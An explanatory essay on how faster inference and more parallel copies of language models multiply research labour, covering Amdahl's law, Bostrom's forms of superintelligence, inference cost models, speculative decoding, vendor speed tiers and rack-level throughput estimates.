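# Inference speed and parallel copies of AI models as multipliers of research output and competitive advantage

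## What it means to multiply AI labour by speed and by copies

A developer can use more computing power to make one copy of a trained AI model work faster or to run more copies at once. Both increase the work the developer gets from the model. This matters most when the work is AI research, because a company that gets more research out of its chips may finish its next model before its rivals finish theirs.

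Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text about the length of a short word or part of one. It writes them in order because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A copy is one running instance of the model with its own task. Many copies can share the same chips and weights and differ only in the text they are working on. An agent is a copy that can also run programs, open files and act on the results over many steps.

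Serial speed is the rate at which one copy works through steps that must follow one another, usually measured in output tokens per second. Throughput is the combined rate of all the copies on a set of chips. If the chips run 200 copies at 50 tokens per second each, serial speed is 50 tokens per second and throughput is 10,000. A 6,000-token answer then has a latency, or delay, of two minutes. Adding chips for another 200 copies would double the throughput but would not change the latency.

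The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a model's serial speed can't be inferred by comparing its chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, with a synapse in the brain, which fires at most about a hundred times a second. On Nvidia's A100, a chip now several generations old, one large matrix multiplication that uses the hardware well takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these in a row for every token, which takes 20 milliseconds and gives a speed of 50 tokens per second. The chip can serve many requests during those 20 milliseconds, so its power shows up much more as throughput than as serial speed.

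### Effective labour

A simple identity connects these quantities to the amount of human-equivalent work that a set of copies performs:

**effective labour = number of copies × speed relative to a human × quality relative to a human**

A hundred copies that work four times as fast as a human researcher, but get half as much out of each step, do the work of 200 researchers. At equal quality, 30 copies per employee working at 30 times human speed would add the labour of 900 people for each employee. But nobody can directly observe the number of copies, their speed relative to humans, or how much they get out of each step.

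A developer knows how many tokens its chips produce in a day, but converting that into a number of workers requires an assumption about how many tokens make up a day's work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives two estimates. The first starts from a human thinking speed of about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses software tasks compiled by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which implies 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) allows for 50,000 to 5 million tokens per researcher-day, a hundredfold range, and any count of workers based on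 it is at least as uncertain.

The same uncertainty affects speed. On the thinking-speed yardstick, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second is six times as fast as a human. On the METR tasks, the same copy would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to do one human hour of work if it wrote all the tokens in sequence, so it could be more than five times slower than a human. The ratio also depends on the task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

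Agents' running time is easier to count than their results. According to OpenAI, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent runtime per eight-hour human day, with many agents running at the same time. The figure measures hours, so an hour that an agent spends on a dead end adds as much to it as an hour that produces a result.

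Quality is the hardest of the three. On tasks that AI cannot do, quality is zero and adding copies makes no difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model in which AI can do some research tasks and only humans can do the rest. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for the first group and at most frees people to concentrate on the second. Even on tasks that AI can do, a ratio may be the wrong way to express quality. Chan and colleagues assume in one calculation that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, but they call the assumption potentially questionable, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear how human researchers, AI capability and computing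 power for experiments combine to produce progress, because this depends on "the returns to intelligence", which they regard as poorly understood. They also found no data on what share of their research budgets developers spend on inference.

The factors are not independent either. A developer can spend a given supply of tokens on more copies or on longer thinking by each copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that extra inference capacity goes to more copies and that research effort grows in line with their number, though it notes that this is open to disagreement. Some evidence suggests that longer thinking helps too. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 worked through the same tasks at four levels of thinking. Its research used computing power more efficiently as it spent more tokens. The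 last step up made it 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more total cost, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so that step may have brought no gain. Filling in the identity with the number of copies possible at a low level of thinking and the quality achieved at a high one will overstate the labour.

### Why ten copies are not one copy at ten times the speed

Multiplying speed by the number of copies gives the same amount of labour for ten copies at normal speed as for one copy at ten times the speed. But the two can take very different amounts of time to finish a project, because some steps need the result of an earlier step.

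The IBM engineer Gene Amdahl made the classic version of this argument about computers in 1967. His paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went on managing data, and that this overhead appeared to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve the overhead but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. The overhead alone would therefore limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors it had. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

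The modern form of the law gives the speedup S from N workers when a share P of the work is open to division among them:

S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − P). Suppose a project would take one copy ten weeks, and 80% of the work can be split among copies. Ten copies would finish that 80% in 0.8 weeks, but the rest would still take two weeks, for a total of 2.8 weeks, or about 3.6 times as fast. A hundred copies would be about 4.8 times as fast, and no number of copies could be more than five times as fast. One copy running at ten times the speed would finish the whole project in one week if it never had to wait for anything.

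Projects usually involve some waiting, whether for a long computation, a delivery or somebody's approval. If waiting takes up 30% of the ten weeks, a worker who is ten times as fast cuts the other seven weeks to 0.7 but still waits for three. The project then takes 3.7 weeks, which is only 2.7 times as fast, and even infinite speed would make it only 3.3 times as fast.

Both limits can apply to one project. In the table below, three of the ten weeks are spent waiting, and copies can share 80% of the work in the remaining seven.

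| Workers | Waiting (weeks) | Sequential work | Shareable work | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten copies | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| One copy, ten times as fast | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Ten copies, each ten times as fast | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

In the last row the developer has a hundred times the labour and finishes about three times sooner.

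This way of counting is pessimistic because it holds the project fixed. A developer with ten unrelated projects can give one to each of ten copies and get ten times the output, even though no single project ends earlier. Waiting time need not be idle either. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about a fictional room in which a year passes for every day outside, makes both points. If Google sent its Android programmers into the room, they would return the next day with a year's worth of patches, which the company would still have to test, review and distribute at the ordinary pace. Unlike the people in the room, a fast digital mind could switch to another task in the meantime, which would increase the total work done without delivering the waiting task any sooner.

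One fast copy of a model has a clear advantage over several slow ones. It can do their tasks in turn, but they can't match its speed on steps that must be done in sequence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Teams also spend time on communication, which Amdahl's formula leaves out. The guide offers one possible counterexample, that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, but questions it because one fast system could take different approaches at different times. These points don't settle whether a developer should buy speed or copies, since a unit of speed and an extra copy do not cost the same.

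### Speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence

Chapter 3 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates speed from copies. It defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a human mind can do, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's simplest example, a simulation of a complete human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times biological speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A dropped teacup would also seem to it to take hours to reach the floor, which illustrates the waiting problem, since outside events seem slower to a mind the faster it runs.

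A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to the reading-group guide, it does best on tasks that break into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, can do intellectual work that humans could not do in practice at any speed. The three forms correspond loosely to the three factors in the identity. Bostrom thought each form could eventually be used to build the others, so that they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually achieve.

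Some of the book's figures don't apply well to language models. In the excerpt on AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares neurons, at 200 cycles per second, with microprocessors, at two billion. The comparison is fair for components, but it does not mean that today's models think ten million times faster than people, for the reason given earlier about matrix multiplications.

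### What copies have that human teams lack

Bostrom's points about copying have held up better. Software can fill the available hardware with exact copies, and Bostrom wrote in a piece for Edge that each new copy can begin fully formed, with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. A new human being starts out helpless and knows nothing its parents learned. Once one copy can do a job, every copy can, so a developer can add workers without hiring or training them, and the supply of chips limits the size of the workforce.

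Copies also work around the clock. An employee on a 40-hour week is away for the other 128 hours, and a copy can run for all 168, which is a factor of 4.2 before any difference in speed. (Anyone using the identity has to count this factor once, under speed or under the number of copies.)

Copies could also share memory. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Present-day agents can share less than this, but they can work from the same files, and one copy can start with the full written context of another's work, where a human colleague would need a briefing. Bostrom also expected a "copy clan" with a common goal to escape the conflicts of purpose that hamper human organisations. A common goal may prevent those conflicts, but it doesn't determine which copy should do what. Identical copies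 also lack the variety of a human team, so a mistake that one copy is prone to make is likely to recur in the rest.

Turning a stock of chips into a lead over competitors takes four steps. First, the chips produce tokens, at a rate that depends on how the developer trades the speed of each copy against the number of copies. Second, the tokens become labour to the extent that the copies can do the work well. Third, the labour produces research progress, limited by sequential steps, duplicated effort and the need for computing power to run experiments. Fourth, the research improves the developer's competitive position if the developer can use the results before its rivals catch up.

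## What sets the speed of one copy and what more speed costs

A language model writes its tokens one after another, so a single copy's speed depends on how long each full pass through its layers takes. To go from 50 tokens per second to 500, a copy would have to cut each pass from 20 milliseconds to two.

### How a model writes one token

The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory next to the chip's processing cores. At each layer, the cores read that layer's weights and multiply them by the numbers that represent the latest token. They also read the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens, so that the new token can depend on what came before. When several chips share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they must exchange these parts before any can start the next multiplication. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software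 picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time for a pass into arithmetic, reading and writing memory, sending data between chips, and latency, which is the fixed delay an operation incurs however little data it handles. With one common protocol, an exchange among the eight chips of an Nvidia H100 server takes at least 30 microseconds, even if the chips have only one byte to combine.

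For one copy on one chip, reading memory takes by far the longest, because the chip has to read the weights again for every token:

**time per token ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth**

An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in memory and can read 3.3 terabytes per second. The chip reads the model's weights from memory each time it generates a token. If the model fills the memory, that takes 24 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 42 tokens per second. Meta's Llama 3 8B is smaller, with eight billion weights of two bytes each. The chip can read them in 4.8 milliseconds, for a limit of about 200 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token is about 16 billion operations, which takes only 16 microseconds on a chip that can do a quadrillion per second. The cores would be idle more than 99% of the time, so the chip can use the same read of the weights to serve other copies with little loss of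 speed.

The bound depends on the bytes a pass reads, which can be far fewer than the bytes in the model. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. If it uses one expert in eight, a pass for a single copy reads an eighth of the expert weights. Copies that share a pass will use different experts, so the pass reads more of the weights. If the experts are chosen at random, a pass for eight copies reads about two thirds of the expert weights, and a pass for 32 copies reads nearly all of them. A mixture-of-experts model therefore runs fastest when it serves one copy, which is also the most expensive way to run it.

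### Spreading the model over more chips

Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the weights can read them in an eighth of the time. The drawback is that they then have to exchange results several times per layer. The paper behind Epoch AI's summary, by Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, begins with a simple equation for this trade-off:

**time per token = 2 × layers × exchanges per layer × hop time × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)**

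The hop time is the delay when one chip passes a message to another, about a microsecond at best. The square root appears because the most efficient way to split a large matrix is into a grid, so that each exchange involves only one row or column of chips. A standard model needs four exchanges per layer.

The table below applies the equation to Llama 3 70B, which has 70.6 billion weights in 80 layers, on H100s.

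| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 88 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 153 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 218 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 102 |

Up to 26 chips, each added chip saves more reading time than it adds in delay. Beyond that, adding chips slows the copy down, however much the customer is willing to pay. Erdil uses this to answer a puzzle that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt raised in 2022. If only bandwidth and arithmetic mattered, a provider could use eight times as many chips to get four times the speed while paying only twice as much per token, and could repeat this indefinitely. Providers don't do this because the delays grow with the number of chips.

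The equation implies that, under realistic assumptions about the shape of models, the best possible speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large is about half as fast. Speed rises only with about the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth cuts the time per token by about 20%. The number of layers and exchanges matters more. Google's PaLM ran two parts of each layer side by side, which can reduce the exchanges from four to two. By the same equation, this would shorten the fastest possible pass of a large model by more than a third.

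The square-root rule fits the available measurements well. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Applied to the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warns against making too much of the agreement, since the equation leaves out several things that should slow large models further, and these seem to roughly cancel out in practice.

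### Speculative decoding

So far each pass has produced one token. Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of a pass of the large model by having a small model guess them first. The large model can check many guesses at once because it already has all the tokens in front of it, and it reads its weights only once to do so. The procedure goes like this:

1. The small model writes a draft of γ tokens, one after another, and the software records the probability q that it gave to each.
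2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass, which gives the probability p that it would have assigned to each of those tokens.
3. The software accepts each token with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is larger than q.
4. At the first rejection, the software throws away the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model had rated too low, in proportion to the shortfall.
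5. The small model starts a new draft from there.

The replacement rule in step 4 makes each possible text exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone. Customers therefore keep the large model's quality, which they would lose by switching to a smaller model.

The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the drafted tokens. If each token has the same chance a of acceptance, Erdil gives the expected number of tokens per round as (1 − a^γ)/(1 − a), where γ is the draft length. Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass, the small one takes 2, and a is 0.8. A draft of four tokens yields 2.95 tokens in 28 milliseconds, or 9.5 milliseconds per token, which raises the copy's speed from 50 tokens per second to 105. A draft of eight lowers the time to 8.7 milliseconds per token. A draft of 16 raises it to 10.7, because the later tokens are rarely accepted but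 the small model still spends time generating them.

For pairs of Llama models, Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the prompts and models. At a rate of 0.8 and a fixed cost per token, Erdil's model predicts that speculative decoding increases speed by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The extra arithmetic adds little time because the cores would otherwise have been idle. In 2024, the leading provider of Llama 3 70B was already faster for its price than Erdil's model allows without speculative decoding or a similar technique, though better communication software than Erdil assumed could also explain some of the difference.

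### The frontier between speed and cost

The full version of Erdil's model combines four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. It assumes that a chip can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so it counts only the slower of the two, then adds the time for exchanges and for starting each operation. It also uses more conservative numbers than the simple equation, such as chips sustaining only 75% of their advertised memory bandwidth and each exchange having a base delay of 6.8 microseconds.

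A program then searches through the ways of running a given language model, varying the number of chips, the batch size (how many copies share a pass), and the method of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into pieces. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips and needs much less communication. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips its own consecutive layers, which helps a large model fit into memory but doesn't make it faster on Nvidia's chips. For every cost per token, the program keeps the fastest arrangement, and these arrangements form the frontier of speed against cost.

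In the simple equation, the fastest possible pass costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. In the full model, network bandwidth makes this range much wider. Chips exchange more data as the batch grows, but the amount of weights they read stays mostly the same. A provider that wants speed therefore runs smaller batches, so each copy bears a larger share of the cost of reading the weights.

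To estimate where on the frontier a provider would operate, Erdil assumed that a token's value rises with some power of the speed at which it arrives. A power of about 3 matched what providers offered in 2024, which would make a token worth eight times as much if it arrived twice as fast. The next table compares the best setups for customers who value speed this much with the fastest setups possible. Both assume eight-bit weights, speculative decoding and H100s at $2 an hour.

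| Model | Speed in the balanced arrangement (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens | Highest possible speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 |

Spending more would have raised the speed to at most about twice the balanced speed, and the final gains are very expensive. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, needs 14 chips serving a single copy to reach its top speed. At the same rental price, that costs about $36 per million tokens, or 33 times the balanced cost for less than twice the speed.

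Long contexts make each new token slower and more expensive to generate, which is a problem for agents that work for hours and build up a long record. Mistral's Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes in its KV cache for each earlier token. With 100,000 tokens of context, it has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token, in addition to its 244 gigabytes of weights. Copies can share one read of the weights, but each needs its own cache, so with more than about seven copies the caches take longer to read than the weights. Erdil estimates that reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of what Large 2 stores.

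Better chips and smaller number formats increase speed only modestly. Over three generations of Nvidia chips (V100, A100 and H100), the highest speed for Llama 3 70B without speculative decoding rose from 105 to 132 to 152 tokens per second. Halving the number of bits per weight cuts the time per token by around 20%, or by more if the model then fits on a single chip or server.

### Chips that keep the weights on the chip

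Another approach is to avoid the trip to separate memory by holding the weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory on the same piece of silicon as the cores. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so the Groq chips in Erdil's comparison have only about 230 megabytes each, and a large model has to run through a long pipeline of them. Their memory bandwidth is up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times that of an H100. The cube-root rule predicts that this would make them only 2.9 times as fast, and in 2024 Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based one.

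Cerebras makes chips the size of a silicon wafer. Each carries 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post on the company's blog. The weights stay in place, and tokens move through the layers from one wafer to the next. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 23 wafers before it stored any KV cache, so the speed requires a lot of silicon per model. Er attributes the slowness of ordinary chips to memory bandwidth, while in Erdil's model more of it comes from delays between chips, at least for short texts. A wafer can ease both constraints, because much of the traffic that would otherwise cross a network stays on one piece of silicon.

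In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Those figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI gave no price and opened the preview to a small group of customers.

Selling a leading model at several times its usual speed does not require specialised chips. Less than two months later, OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of the newer GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports up to eight times the standard speed. Part of the gain came from software. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's head of computing technology, told Nvidia that OpenAI had used its internal models to optimise inference on the chips. *最高每秒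 300 个词元* (IT之家, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology press, gives the top speed as 300 tokens per second in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Erdil's model puts the limit for large models on H100s well below that.

### What customers pay for speed

A speed tier lets a customer run the same model faster at a higher price per token. When Anthropic introduced one for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it charged six times the standard price, or $150 per million output tokens, for 2.5 times the speed, according to dogwiz-blog's *Fast Mode* (2026), a summary of the company's documentation.

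The surcharge has since come down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode for that model, released in November 2026, that runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price, or $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens instead of $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Fast mode* also lists double the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has run at up to 2.5 times the standard speed in that mode since the end of July. Lower serving costs, thinner margins and competition between the two companies could each explain the drop, but prices alone aren't enough to determine which did.

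IT之家 lists Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra at $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens, for up to six times the standard speed in the API. These prices are six times the standard ones, which were $10 and $50.

| Tier | Speed against standard | Price per token against standard | Spending per minute of output against standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode | 2.5× | 6× | 15× |
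| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast mode | 2.5× | 2× | 5× |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | 2.5× | 2× | 5× |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast (API) | 6× | 6× | 36× |

The last column is the product of the other two, because a faster copy writes more tokens per minute and each token costs more. If prices roughly follow chip use, it is also the number of standard copies that one fast copy displaces. A developer could run five standard copies of Fable 5.2 for the price of one fast copy, and together they would write twice as many tokens. With GPT-6 Astra, it could run 36 standard copies for the price of one Ultrafast copy and get six times as many tokens. At these prices, speed is worth buying only when the work can't be split among copies or when finishing sooner is valuable in itself.

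The value of extra speed depends on the customer. Opus 4.6's fast mode was worth its price only if the value of a token rose almost with the square of its speed. For Fable 5.2, it is enough if the value rises slightly less than in proportion to speed. Erdil inferred from the market in 2024 that value rises with the cube of speed, which would make every tier in the table a bargain. But Anthropic recommends fast mode mainly for interactive work, such as live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks where speed matters less. People who are waiting for an answer evidently value speed much more than people who have left an agent to work overnight. A developer in a race might value speed for overnight work too, if the next stage of its research can't start without the result.

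The advertised speeds are also maximums. GPT-5.6 Sol would write about 135 tokens per second at 2.5 times the standard speed, but OpenAI guaranteed only more than 80 for 99% of the tier's traffic. Anthropic's *Fast mode* notes that its tier speeds up output but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token, so it helps less with short answers to long prompts. Switching to fast mode partway through a conversation also costs extra, because the two speeds keep separate caches. With 200,000 tokens of context on Fable 5.2, the switch costs $3.20, while reading the same text from the standard cache costs $0.04.

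These offers change quickly. By late November, requests for fast mode on Opus 4.6 ran at standard speed, and Anthropic had removed the option for Opus 4.7 and scheduled its removal for Opus 4.8. OpenAI extended Ultrafast to GPT-6.1 Sol in the autumn. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that Ultrafast is also available in the API for both models that replaced GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in November.

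### Token speed and time per task

An agent that has to write 100,000 tokens in sequence takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second and just over two minutes at 750. It also has to wait for its tools, however fast the model is. The next table adds ten minutes for 40 tool calls, such as running a program or loading a web page, at 15 seconds each.

| Tokens per second | Writing only (minutes) | With tool calls (minutes) | Speedup with tool calls |
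|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 1.0 |
| 125 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 1.9 |
| 300 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 750 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 3.5 |

A copy that writes 15 times as fast finishes the task 3.5 times as fast. Going from 300 to 750 tokens per second saves only about three minutes, because the copy spends most of the remaining time waiting. If one of the tool calls starts an hour-long experiment, the fastest copy finishes only 1.4 times as fast as the slowest. 100,000 output tokens from GPT-6 Astra still cost $5 at standard speed and $30 on Ultrafast, however long the agent spends waiting.

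Cerebras reports that in its own test, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished the tasks in GDP-Val, a collection of professional assignments, 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, with no loss of quality. If the tokens really came 14 times as fast and nothing else changed, generating them took about 88% of the standard version's time, and even instant generation would have made the work less than nine times as fast. This is only a rough guide, because Cerebras sells the hardware and did not break the result down by cause. It also applies to office work, where an agent rarely has to wait hours for an experiment.

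Time per task also depends on how many tokens a model needs, which varies a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a newer version of the same benchmark while writing 22% fewer tokens. At equal token speed, it would finish writing 1.28 times as fast, at no extra charge. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, although GPT-6 Astra's standard token speed is lower by the published figures. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded more often (72.6% against 65.7%). A new model can thus save about as much time as a speed tier would, and a model that produces more tokens per second can still take longer per task.

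A developer can also trade extra speed for accuracy. Epoch AI compared models from many providers and found that halving the error rate typically makes a model two to six times slower, depending on the task. The slowdown comes from both larger models and longer thinking. Without thinking first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, correctly answered 66% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens, it reached 77% but took almost nine times as long. Raising the budget to 64,000 tokens increased the time by another 45% and left the score at 77%.

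The comparison covers models up to at least May 2025, and newer models may do better in the same time. If the range still holds, a fast mode at 2.5 times the speed would let a developer halve the error rate without any delay on the most favourable tasks, but it would be much too slow to do so on the least favourable. A tier at six times the speed would be enough across the whole range. For research, halving the error rate may be a better use of speed than finishing early, since an agent that makes half as many mistakes starts fewer experiments that someone has to repeat.

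## How many copies a stock of chips can run

When a chip serves a single copy, its cores are idle almost all the time. With batching, the chip uses those idle cores by reading each layer's weights once and multiplying them by the latest token of every copy in the batch before going on to the next layer. In a model that uses every weight for every token, a pass for two copies takes barely longer than a pass for one and produces two tokens, so throughput almost doubles.

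The gain shrinks as the batch grows. Each copy adds arithmetic, and at some batch size the cores have no idle time left. Beyond that point, another copy slows the others without increasing total throughput. Each copy also has its own KV cache, which the chip must read on every pass, so adding copies makes passes longer and slows each copy. The chip's memory also limits how many copies it can run at once.

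### Reading the input and writing the output

A model first processes its input, which may be a short question or the long record of an agent's work so far, in a stage called prefill. All the input tokens already exist, so the chips can process thousands of them together after reading the weights once, and arithmetic takes most of the time. The model then writes its answer in a stage called decode. Each pass yields only one token per copy, or a few with speculative decoding, and reading memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

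The KV cache stores the results of prefill for use during decode. At every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information that later tokens take from it. Prefill stores the keys and values of the whole input. During decode, the chips read them back for each new token and add that token's own key and value. Without the cache, the model would process the entire text again for every token it writes.

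Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, so a provider can run both at once on the same chips. While the chips read memory for the copies that are generating text, their spare cores process pieces of the next inputs, a technique called chunked prefill.

### The capacity of one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses these ideas to estimate how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. It starts with one GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips with 13.4 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 576 terabytes per second. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model that has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. Each request is assumed to have 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

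Suppose the rack serves a batch of B such requests. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request, 1 for the input and 0.5 for the output. To write 1,000 tokens, the rack must also read the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds whatever the batch size. Prefill adds about one more millisecond, and reading the caches adds half a millisecond per request. Arithmetic and memory reading overlap, so only the longer of the two counts:

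**time per batch in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B**

**throughput = 1,000 × B ÷ time per batch**

Reading memory and doing the arithmetic take equal time at a batch size of about 870. Below that, reading memory takes longer, and adding copies raises throughput because they share the same reading of the weights. Above it, arithmetic takes longer and throughput stays at about 670,000 tokens per second, so every additional copy slows the rest. The rack's memory would hold around 46,000 caches, since each occupies only about 0.28 gigabytes at this length.

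Real racks perform worse than their specifications suggest, so Epoch AI fitted three corrections to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an open, vendor-neutral benchmark of AI chips and the software that runs on them. In the best fit, the chips achieve 65% of their advertised arithmetic and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, and each token has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time spent sending data between chips, which the formula leaves out.

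The next table applies the formula with and without these corrections, leaving out speculative decoding in both cases.

| Copies per rack | Ideal throughput (tokens per second) | Ideal speed per copy | Corrected throughput (tokens per second) | Corrected speed per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,088 | 12,400 | 124 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 766 | 93,000 | 107 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 333 | 178,000 | 89 |
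| 4,500 | 667,000 | 148 | 292,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 667,000 | 67 | 356,000 | 36 |

With the corrections, going from 100 copies to 10,000 raises throughput 29-fold and slows each copy to 29% of its former speed. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 4,500 copies instead of 870, because the chips fall further short of their advertised bandwidth than of their advertised arithmetic. Throughput keeps rising beyond that point because all the copies share the fixed delay.

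Epoch AI's full model includes speculative decoding and gives 400,000 tokens per second per rack, down from a little over 600,000 before the corrections. Epoch AI required each user to receive at least 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed of the developer's own service at the time. At 35 tokens per second each, a rack producing 400,000 can run about 11,000 copies simultaneously, or about 160 per chip.

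The figure for a full rack is an extrapolation, because the measured runs with the highest throughput used far fewer than 72 chips. A rack would also run fewer copies of the leading closed models, which are probably a good deal larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI concludes from the prices that it is significantly larger. Dividing by 35 gives only the number of copies that are busy with a request. A rack could support more agents if they often wait for a program to finish, as long as there is somewhere to store their caches.

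### Why long contexts matter so much for agents

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which have 50% more arithmetic capacity. Together they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated their combined output for three input lengths, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The last column divides that combined output by 35 tokens per second per copy to give the number of copies the racks could run at once.

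| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Simultaneous copies |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

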